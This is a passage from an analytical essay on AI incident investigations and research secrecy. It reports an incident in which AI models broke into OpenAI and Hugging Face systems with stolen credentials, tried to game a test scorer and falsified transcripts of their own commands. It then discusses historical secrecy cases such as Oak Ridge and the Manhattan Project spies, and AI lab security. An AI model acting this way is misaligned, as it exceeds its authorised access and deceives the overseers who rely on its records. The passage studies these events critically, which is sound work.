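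The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed it, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. Everything else was out of scope, including how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

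OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, as their report states. By OpenAI's account, a model first gained administrator access to an internal software store on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Nearly all the records the investigators read date from on or after 7 July, the day OpenAI launched the tests that led to the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, instead gave 7–13 July as the period OpenAI had defined, and some critics repeated this. Both periods leave out the models' first unauthorized messages in May and their break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

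The investigators could not run the prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the models involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. So the investigators could not test how it would behave in a slightly different situation.

They did get about 1,300 transcripts of what the models had done and thought, many of them millions of tokens (pieces of words) long. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words, or roughly 160,000 tokens. In six days, three people could read about 2.9 million tokens, which might cover only one transcript.

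So the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that accounted for the other 5%. Sol missed a lot of data when it made an early chart. Another copy invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever model it was reading about. In one case, a model had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators never caught Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

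### What the investigation found

Even under these conditions, the investigators corrected an important part of the story. Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the models were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up a message board, the models worked out how to generate the secret codes that proved success. But they wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so hundreds of them looked for ways to make a fake solution appear genuine.

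About 1,200 copies of the models used the board and roughly 700 joined the attack, even though they recognized it was outside their task. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, a model falsified its actions by appearing to run one command while running another. The examples the investigators found were all small experiments. Common Dreams cited an article by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI as evidence that the models had hidden their behavior from OpenAI's staff. That claim goes further than the report, in which the models' written reasoning about falsifying transcripts was always about the automatic scorer.

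The falsified transcripts are still a problem for anyone who audits a lab by reading its records. If a model can alter the record of its own actions, an investigator also needs logs from machines that the model can't access.

OpenAI had planned only two days of visits. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which the company had selected. They received a much fuller set on the third, and their understanding of events "shifted greatly", as Greenblatt wrote in a post quoted by Jackson and Ford. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan, the public would probably have got a much less accurate account, and nobody outside the company would have known.

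OpenAI also had some control over what they published. It could remove any non-public information, but the public report had to state whether anything important was missing. OpenAI let them quote 30 passages of the models' reasoning word for word, while their private report to the company had included more than 100.

### The comparison with air-crash investigators

Jackson and Ford gave OpenAI credit for inviting independent researchers, but objected that the company had chosen them and decided what they saw. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong was glad that OpenAI had allowed the investigation, but called the team far too small and its scope far too narrow. Commenters there wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary.

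The Board decides for itself what to investigate and can demand records that an airline would rather keep private. It relies on manufacturers for technical help, and it can't ground a plane, so another agency has to act on its findings. An investigator with similar powers could have chosen the dates at OpenAI and asked for a supervised test of the encrypted prototype. But the Board would be a poor model for preventing a first catastrophe, because it starts work only after a crash.

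METR's own requests are similar. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to keep track of all such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It wants these researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples of the behavior. In some cases, METR would like a company to retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behavior disappears. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but they could not run the main model or examine how it had been trained.

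### Stronger oversight and its difficulties

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as computing power, because better algorithms let a lab build a more capable model with the same amount of computing power.

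In another proposal, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Labs would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded cheating in that stage, so a limit on loss alone would not have revealed the problem. The limits would also rely on each lab to measure its own models.

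Cost is a weak objection to stronger oversight. The investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing. At that price, similar investigations of all 44 incidents in METR's May report would cost about $18 million, which the largest AI companies could easily afford. Most of those incidents were also much simpler than the one at OpenAI. Finding the people to do this work would be harder. Three respected researchers could barely keep up with one incident, and California has assigned the review of incident reports to an office that mainly prepares for earthquakes and wildfires.

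Capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a more serious worry. METR refuses payment for such assessments, but it depends on good relations with the companies. Wijk and colleagues admitted that their wish not to discourage other labs from inviting investigators had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. A legal right of access would remove this pressure, because investigators would no longer need an invitation.

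Laws also change slowly. New York's law will take effect more than a year after Hochul first signed it. California's Department of Technology has until January 2027 to make its first recommendations on the computing threshold, and the legislature would then have to act on them.

Governments have found it easier to agree on general promises. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

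Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for describing AI as "normal technology", doubt that controlling a few labs is the right approach. They argue that a model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email may be an advertisement or a fraud, depending on what the sender does next. They would therefore put most defenses where attacks arrive, in email filters and secure software. They support transparency and incident reporting but oppose rules that would restrict powerful AI to a handful of companies.

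The Hugging Face incident partly supports them, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the models out itself. But the models had found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and according to The Decoder they carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days. Hugging Face also had no control over the tests that the attack came from, and while those tests continued, the models broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

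## Does secrecy keep developers from finding their own mistakes?

The research closure in Yudkowsky's standard would have labs show outsiders less of their work, and outsiders can check only what they are shown. Critics of closure argue that people are bad at finding their own mistakes. Because a system's designers share whatever assumption misled them, a newcomer is more likely to notice the error, but closure keeps newcomers out.

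Suppose a safety plan contains a fatal flaw, and each qualified reader has a 2% chance of noticing it. A closed team of 20 has about a one in three chance of finding it. If 200 outsiders also read the plan, the chance rises to about 99%. This assumes the outsiders read carefully and think independently. It also ignores any rivals among the 200 who would use the plan to build their own system.

### Oak Ridge

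When the United States built the first atomic bombs, scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapon, and a plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, the explosive kind, from ordinary uranium. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the Army wanted to keep all knowledge of the bomb at Los Alamos. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium, but the workers under them did not.

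When the physicist Emilio Segrè went to Oak Ridge to help the staff measure the purity of their uranium, he saw them wheeling a large container of uranium solution. He asked whether they planned to handle the purified solution the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

The Army had thought about the danger. Its officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needs, and that the plant would never hold that much. But nobody at Oak Ridge had heard that water slows neutrons down and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium, which was elementary at Los Alamos. Feynman estimated that a hundredth of the amount could start a chain reaction in water and kill the people nearby with radiation.

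Feynman inspected the plant and found it worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room, but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining neutrons. Feynman answered that they could not follow rules they did not understand. The colonel agreed, and Oak Ridge set up its own groups to do the calculations and began to redesign its plants.

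At the adequate level of Yudkowsky's standard, people have only the information they need for their work. During the Manhattan Project, the Army followed this rule and misjudged who needed what. The rule is safe only if somebody knows both the secret and everything other people are doing, but the scientists who understood slow neutrons had not seen how Oak Ridge stored its uranium.

Still, Segrè belonged to the project, so the Army could find the mistake by letting its own people talk to one another, without publishing anything. Los Alamos already worked this way. Serber's *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) describes the relief of scientists who had previously been allowed to know only what touched their own work, and who learned on arrival what they were building. In return, they accepted barbed wire and limits on travel. So Oak Ridge is good evidence against secrecy between people on the same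 project, but much weaker evidence against keeping secrets from outsiders. Openness inside the project also carried a risk, since Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists at Los Alamos, was passing secrets to Soviet intelligence.

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, held that separating the teams had also delayed the bomb. Nobody could rerun the project without the separation to check, but the experience of Feynman's own group provides limited evidence. The Army had sent young technicians to run calculating machines at Los Alamos without telling them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the purpose, they finished nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Feynman credited the explanation, but he had also just replaced a manager who was neglecting the work, and the group had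 learned to run two or three problems at once. The explanation therefore probably accounts for only part of the gain.

### Chernobyl

The usual story of Chernobyl is that Soviet secrecy hid a known fault from the people at the controls. The record is more complicated.

Operators slow a reactor by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into its core. In Chernobyl-type reactors, a length of graphite hung below each rod. When a rod was fully raised, water filled the lowest part of its channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so when the rod started to come down and the graphite pushed the water out, the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly strengthened. An emergency shutdown could therefore begin with a surge of power.

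Staff at another plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, discovered this in 1983. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the chief designer told the other plants and said he would correct the rods, but he never did. The plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended, and the matter was apparently forgotten. Many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, but they did in April 1986, in almost every detail.

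Anatoly Dyatlov, then the plant's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's documentation did not mention the problem. He had an interest in blaming the designers, but the IAEA's experts also found that the operators did not understand how dangerous it was to raise nearly all the rods. The operators also did not know what had caused a similar accident near Leningrad in 1975, because the organizations that ran the plants did not share such information.

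The experts blamed poor communication, a weak regulator and the lack of independent review more than deliberate concealment. News of the fault reached the other plants, but nobody acted on it. Openness wouldn't have helped unless someone who received the warning also had a reason to take it seriously. But the experts thought an independent review of the design would "surely" have exposed its defects, which supports the critics of secrecy.

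The critics can also point to what happened after the accident. In August 1986 Soviet scientists presented an explanation in Vienna that blamed the operators and left out the rods, and the IAEA's advisers found it plausible. Analysts in other countries then tried to reproduce the power surge from the Soviet figures. Some could not, so they looked for another cause and proposed the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. Outsiders with incomplete data and no access to the plant had worked out in about a year what the designers had known since 1983.

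### The Clipper chip

Outside criticism is standard practice in cryptography. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have assumed that an enemy will learn how a cipher works, so a good design must stay secure even if everything except the key is public.

In 1993 the US government proposed an exception, the Clipper chip, which used a classified cipher. The chip would encrypt people's communications but let the police decrypt them with keys held by government agencies. Each transmission included a field identifying the key the police needed, and the receiving device would decrypt the transmission only if a checksum in that field was correct.

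In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that this check was far too weak. The checksum had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random fields until the device accepted one, which would take less than an hour on average. The encryption would still work, but the field would be useless to the police. The government had built the scheme around police access, but its own specialists had failed to protect that access.

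Blaze found the flaw while the cipher was still secret, because he had an early device to experiment with. He didn't need the complete design, only access and the freedom to publish. An AI lab could similarly let outsiders test a model without telling them how to build it.

Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone finds a flaw quickly. In 2022, two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate for a new encryption standard, after cryptographers had studied the idea behind it for eleven years. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core. It did little harm because the world did not yet depend on SIKE. A lab in Yudkowsky's dangerous year could not wait eleven years for critics to find its mistakes.

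### How open is AI research?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom, who co-developed the race model, assessed several kinds of openness separately. He thought more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term. In the long term, he thought openness about safety methods and a developer's goals was probably good, but he was more worried about sharing source code, science and possibly capabilities, because this keeps rivals close together.

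Labs have since become more secretive about the things that worried him. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the main sources of its training text. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither, citing competition and safety. In the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed some of their questions. Developers were especially reluctant to discuss training data and computing power.

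Open-weight models, which anyone can download, partly make up for this. When OpenAI examined GPT-4o's internals to find out why training on bad code made it malicious in general, no outsider could repeat the work on that model. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied the same effect in an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained copies of the model on different kinds of harmful data and found that the misbehavior had a similar internal pattern in each. Using a pattern from one copy, they could suppress the misbehavior in others. They needed access to the model's internals to do this, and their result meant that people no longer had to take OpenAI's word for the general finding.

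But the model they used was much weaker than the best models at the time. If a fault appears only in the most capable systems, as Yudkowsky feared, outsiders can't study it in a weaker one. If a lab releases the weights of its most capable system for outsiders to study, it can never take the weights back.

### Can a lab share safety findings and keep the rest?

Defenders of the standard can reply that closure was meant to cover knowledge that helps others build more powerful AI. A list of ways a model deceives people does not obviously help a rival do that. If labs can separate the two kinds of knowledge, they can keep the first secret and still let outsiders criticize the second.

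| | What outsiders could find | What a rival or thief would gain | Who could safely have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Causes of misbehavior inside the model | The whole model, with removable safeguards | Evaluators working on the lab's own machines |
| Training methods | Faulty rewards and mistaken assumptions | A cheaper way to build a similar model | A few investigators under strict rules |
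| Safety results | Errors in tests, and remedies worth copying | Sometimes a better product | Usually everyone |
| Incident records | Causes that several labs share | Little, once the lab has fixed the weakness | Everyone, after repairs |

Incident records are the easiest information to share. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to find incidents of its own, and an admission that a company reacted too slowly doesn't help anyone build an AGI. But such admissions are embarrassing, so a lab might be tempted to withhold them and cite closure as the reason.

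It is also easy to decide whether to keep weights secret, because a thief gains everything at once and evaluators can work with them without taking a copy. The decision is harder for training methods, because they are both what outsiders often need to explain a failure and what a rival would most like to know. The investigators at OpenAI could not examine how training had produced the behavior they saw.

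Safety results are the hardest to handle, because some of them also make AI more capable. Christiano and others developed a way of training models on human judgments, partly as alignment research. In 2022 OpenAI used this approach on a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The approach later helped make ChatGPT a success, which sped up the race between labs.

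MIRI itself could not cleanly separate alignment research from work that might help people build more capable AI. Partly for this reason, it decided in 2018 to keep most of its new alignment research private by default. That research program largely failed. Outsiders had seen too little of it to point out its mistakes, though perhaps no critic could have saved it.

So a lab can separate most of what it knows, but someone has to decide the doubtful cases. If the lab alone decides, it may repeat the Army's mistake at Oak Ridge and withhold a fact from the one person who would have seen the danger. An outside evaluator with broad access could review these decisions without publishing anything.

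### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In 2026 AI companies had to decide whether to publish their results about the encryption that protects the internet. They published some and withheld others.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result threatened any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both immediately. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was just choosing new ones.

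Outsiders could also check the work, though some results were easier to check than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could run the HAWK attack on a weakened version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was only a speedup, which is harder to confirm. Even a computer-checked proof may need a human expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

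The companies treated their other discoveries very differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not regard the weaknesses as an immediate threat. The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not have them.

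The government had known for months. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, feared that China would steal the work. The administration asked the labs to pause it, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

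Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, agreed in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that researchers should be careful about disclosing attacks on systems in use, especially when defenders need time to prepare. But she rejected the other half of this policy, slowing the research itself. She argued that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of labs, and that a pause would not stop an adversary from making it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

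Events mostly support her. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so others may well do the same, and secrecy delays that only for a limited time. The research also gave defenders a warning they would not otherwise have had. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the new standards in several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A pause could still be worthwhile if thieves are likely to get the results before everyone else has moved to the new standards, because they can't steal an attack that the lab hasn't discovered.

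Withholding the findings also caused problems. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the new post-quantum methods, and independent cryptographers soon explained that it was not practical. They could not assess the secret findings in the same way. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge the danger, while the price of Bitcoin plunged. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed but could not yet give all the details. He told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common cryptographic methods. This advice was useful to defenders, but it also showed attackers where to look.

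Some critics remained despite the secrecy. The NSA has expert codebreakers who had not made the discoveries themselves, and British officials also confirmed that there was an undisclosed problem. But secrecy can hide a regulator's mistakes as well as a lab's. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If the administration's reasons stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether they were good, and other labs can't look for the same fault in their own models.

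The companies could keep the attack on encryption secret and still tell everyone what to use instead, because cryptographers had already spent years developing the replacement and trying to break it in public. A lab that found a deep flaw in its method of aligning an AGI might have no replacement to recommend, and there might be no agency that understood the problem better than its own staff. It would then need outside researchers to look for a remedy, and would have to tell them a great deal about how the system worked.

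## Can an AI project keep its secrets?

A lab may decide that secrecy is worth its drawbacks and still fail to keep its secrets. The Manhattan Project is a good test, because few organizations have tried harder to keep secrets. By some estimates more than 600,000 people worked on it, and the vast majority did not know its purpose, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* Security officers read mail, listened to telephone calls, and posed as hotel clerks and gamblers to get close to suspects.

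Manhattan Project investigators looked into more than 1,500 leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most were careless talk. In 1943, for example, investigators traced a series of sermons in the South about the energy in uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

They also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage. The project's internal history, written in 1944, claimed that quick action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out. Steven Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, explains that this was wrong. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, points out that the officers caught no spies at Los Alamos.

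### The spies

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and Communist, came to the United States with a British team. Britain vouched for him, and the Americans made no inquiries of their own. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium-235 that Oak Ridge used, and then spent almost two years at Los Alamos. He gave the Soviet Union detailed written data from both jobs, as well as early ideas for a hydrogen bomb. The FBI and British intelligence identified him in August 1949 with the help of decrypted Soviet cables. He confessed the following January, three and a half years after leaving Los Alamos.

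David Greenglass, an Army machinist, made molds for the explosives that compress the core of a plutonium bomb. He handed over sketches of the molds and a diagram of the bomb. Fuchs described his courier, Harry Gold, to the FBI, and Gold led agents to Greenglass in June 1950.

Theodore Hall was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. In October 1944, around his 19th birthday, he went to New York on leave and looked for a Soviet agent. His account of the plutonium bomb filled gaps in Fuchs's account and let the Soviets check one against the other. American codebreakers identified Hall in 1949, and the FBI questioned him in March 1951, but he denied everything and nobody charged him. Wellerstein attributes this to a lack of evidence, since Hall had used a different courier and Gold could not testify against him. The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* suggests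 that the Air Force protected him because his brother was designing its missile engines.

George Koval grew up in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union and trained there as a military intelligence officer. After he returned to the US, the Army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge to monitor radiation. The job gave him top-secret clearance, a jeep and access to the whole site. He later moved to a plant in Ohio that made polonium for the bomb's trigger. He reported on the layout of both sites and on production methods, according to a CIA-published review of his biography (2021). Koval left the country in 1948, and the FBI began looking for him in 1954. The public learned about him in 2007, when Vladimir Putin honored him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*.

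At least one more spy worked at Los Alamos, the engineer Oscar Seborer. An informant led the FBI to him after he had fled, and his role stayed hidden in FBI files until Klehr and Haynes (2019) described it in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*.

The people guarding the secret did not know they had lost it. In August 1950 a top-secret memo from AFSA (1950), the American codebreaking agency, stated that the FBI had arrested all the major figures in the atomic spy ring, but Hall was then free in Chicago. An AI lab could likewise slow down to work on safety because it was confident in its lead, unaware that a theft had already erased it.

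### How much time did the spies save?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) estimated that spies had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. The report listed four spies, including the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo, who had fled to the Soviet Union but may not have passed on anything during the war. The list did not include Hall, Koval or Seborer.

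Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought Fuchs alone had saved the Soviets one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a 1950 newspaper report. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, estimates that all Soviet intelligence together saved a year or two. Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who wrote a book about Hall, estimated that he and Fuchs saved two to five years.

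Wellerstein thinks it is very hard to give a number, because the Soviets did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated all the work. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, could not tell his colleagues that the information existed. He suggested promising ideas in meetings and seminars, and his colleagues then did their own research, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

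The higher estimates also have to account for uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secured 97% of the world's known supply. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, argues that the uranium shortage and the ruined state of Soviet industry slowed the Soviet bomb most. If a country needs four years to produce its plutonium and three to design a bomb, and does both at once, stealing the complete design saves no time. Spies help more if they also explain how to run the factories, as Fuchs and Koval did.

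A stolen design may not even work. Fuchs gave the Soviets early American plans for a hydrogen bomb, and they worked on them without success until early 1954, when they found a better approach themselves. David Holloway concludes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Fuchs's information did not give them a workable design.

### Secrets that held

The bomb did stay secret from Germany. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein examines conversations among captured German physicists, which the British secretly recorded. The physicists recalled a few hints from 1940, before the project had really begun, and a rumor that the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden.

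Britain kept two other secrets for decades:

| Secret | Insiders | Who was looking | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| The atomic bomb | More than 600,000 workers by some estimates, most of them ignorant of its purpose | The Soviet Union, very hard | Not even until the end of the war |
| Reading Germany's Enigma messages | About 9,000 people at Bletchley Park by 1945 | Germany, which trusted its machine | Throughout the war against Germany, and until the 1970s for most of the public |
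| Public-key cryptography | A small group at the British agency GCHQ | Nobody who knew it existed | 27 years, but outsiders rediscovered it within about six |

Thousands of people kept quiet about Bletchley Park for almost thirty years, so a large staff does not make secrecy impossible. But John Cairncross, who worked there, passed decrypted messages to the Soviet Union. German officers suspected several times that the Allies were reading their messages, but their experts kept concluding that Enigma was safe. In both wartime projects, the enemy did not learn the secret, but the Soviet Union, then an ally, did because it had recruited people inside.

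Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ proposed it in 1970, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson soon found practical methods. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who didn't know about this work, published the idea in 1976. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997, according to the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. By then the rest of the world had been using the invention for years, so for most of that time the secrecy gave Britain no lead.

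### The odds of a leak

Suppose each insider has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others. With 1,000 insiders, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 100 insiders it is about 10%. Over two years, the longer of the leads Yudkowsky asked for, the figures rise to 86% and 18%. A lab with 1,000 insiders could keep its two-year risk at 10% only if each insider's chance of leaking in a year were about one in 19,000.

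This explains why Yudkowsky wanted to limit the information to people who need it. Dean said in 1950 that about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, and even a group that small can include a spy like Klaus Fuchs.

In practice, some insiders are more likely to leak than others. If 999 are perfectly loyal and one is a trained spy like Koval, the average chance of leaking may still be 0.1% per person, but a leak is nearly certain. Good screening can therefore prevent more leaks than reducing the number of staff, although it can also miss spies, as it did when the Army cleared Koval.

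Insiders also influence one another and react to the same events, so they do not leak independently. Hall feared what the United States would do with a monopoly on the bomb, and several senior scientists on the project shared his worry. A lab that planned to stop all its rivals would give its own staff a similar motive, and several might leak at once.

The calculation also treats all leaks alike, though a casual remark does much less damage than the leak of a full design. It counts only people who choose to talk. That leaves out hackers, who can steal secrets without an insider's help, and the lab's own AI models, which now have access to much of what its staff know. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, publicly posted results that were meant only for colleagues.

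### How secure are AI labs?

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A lab at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 protects against criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 against the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 against those states' top-priority operations.

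Yudkowsky's "adequate" grade requires that a major government be unable to steal the code quietly without a special effort. This is close to level 4. But a government that understood what an AGI could do would surely make that effort, so a lab in the dangerous year would need level 5.

*Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, notes that no lab publishes its security level. Several signs suggest that nobody has reached level 5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, proposes a national effort to get there. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out detailed requirements, was only in its first revision in 2026. That summer, OpenAI's own models gained administrator access to one of its internal systems. A company that cannot keep its models out of such a system would probably struggle to keep out a determined state.

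A lab's methods are harder to guard than its model weights. It can keep the weights in a few well-protected places, but its methods are spread across documents, messages and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. Its main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the top two security levels, a lab might also need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Some of these measures could take years and require government help. Dividing knowledge also brings back the danger that Segrè and Feynman found at Oak Ridge, where workers hadn't been told enough to handle uranium safely.

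The known thefts from AI companies required far less than a state's full effort. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that the documents concerned Google's AI chip technology and that he wanted them for a startup in China. Prosecutors said he had begun uploading files to a personal account in May 2022, and Google did not discover this until December 2023.

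In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its employees and board that April, but the public learned of the theft more than a year later, from the New York Times. The company's executives, who believed the hacker was a private individual, did not inform the FBI.

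Competitors can also learn from a model without stealing its weights, by asking it millions of questions and training their own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. A lab can limit suspicious accounts, but better security for the weights would not have prevented this, because a lab that sells access to a model has to show customers its answers.

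### How long a lead can secrecy protect?

Wellerstein explains that Groves and other well-informed generals wanted secrecy to make the bomb slower and more expensive for the Soviet Union to build, and did not expect it to keep the bomb from the Soviets forever. Closure would have a similar purpose in Yudkowsky's scenario, where the leading project has to stay one to two years ahead.

Current leads appear shorter. Open-weight models are a convenient measure because anyone can download and test them. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put them six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones,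 whose questions developers can't see in advance. The private tests are probably the better guide, since a developer can train a model to do well on public questions.

The gap can also look different from one test to the next. When Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, its own results showed the model ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

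None of these figures directly measures the lead Yudkowsky had in mind. The leading labs have stronger unreleased models, so they may be further ahead than the comparisons suggest. But a lab's nearest competitor may be another closed lab only weeks behind.

Perfect secrecy would lengthen these leads only to the extent that rivals now depend on stolen or copied work. If espionage saved the Soviets one to two years, it shortened the gap between the first American and Soviet tests by a fifth to a third. If theft and copying have shortened the lag of open-weight models by the same proportion, a lag of four to seven months would have been about five to ten months without them. With Albright and Kunstel's highest estimate, it would have been roughly 9 to 16 months. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that rivals would have to depend very heavily on stolen work before closure alone could secure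 a two-year lead.

The Soviet case also casts some doubt on Yudkowsky's guess that a rival who learned the key ideas could build an AGI with a tenth of the labor. The Soviets had excellent information but saved much less than nine-tenths of their time. However, they still had to find uranium and build reactors, while a rival AI company may already have the computing power it needs. If it doesn't, a shortage of chips could delay it more than a shortage of ideas, as a shortage of uranium delayed the Soviets.

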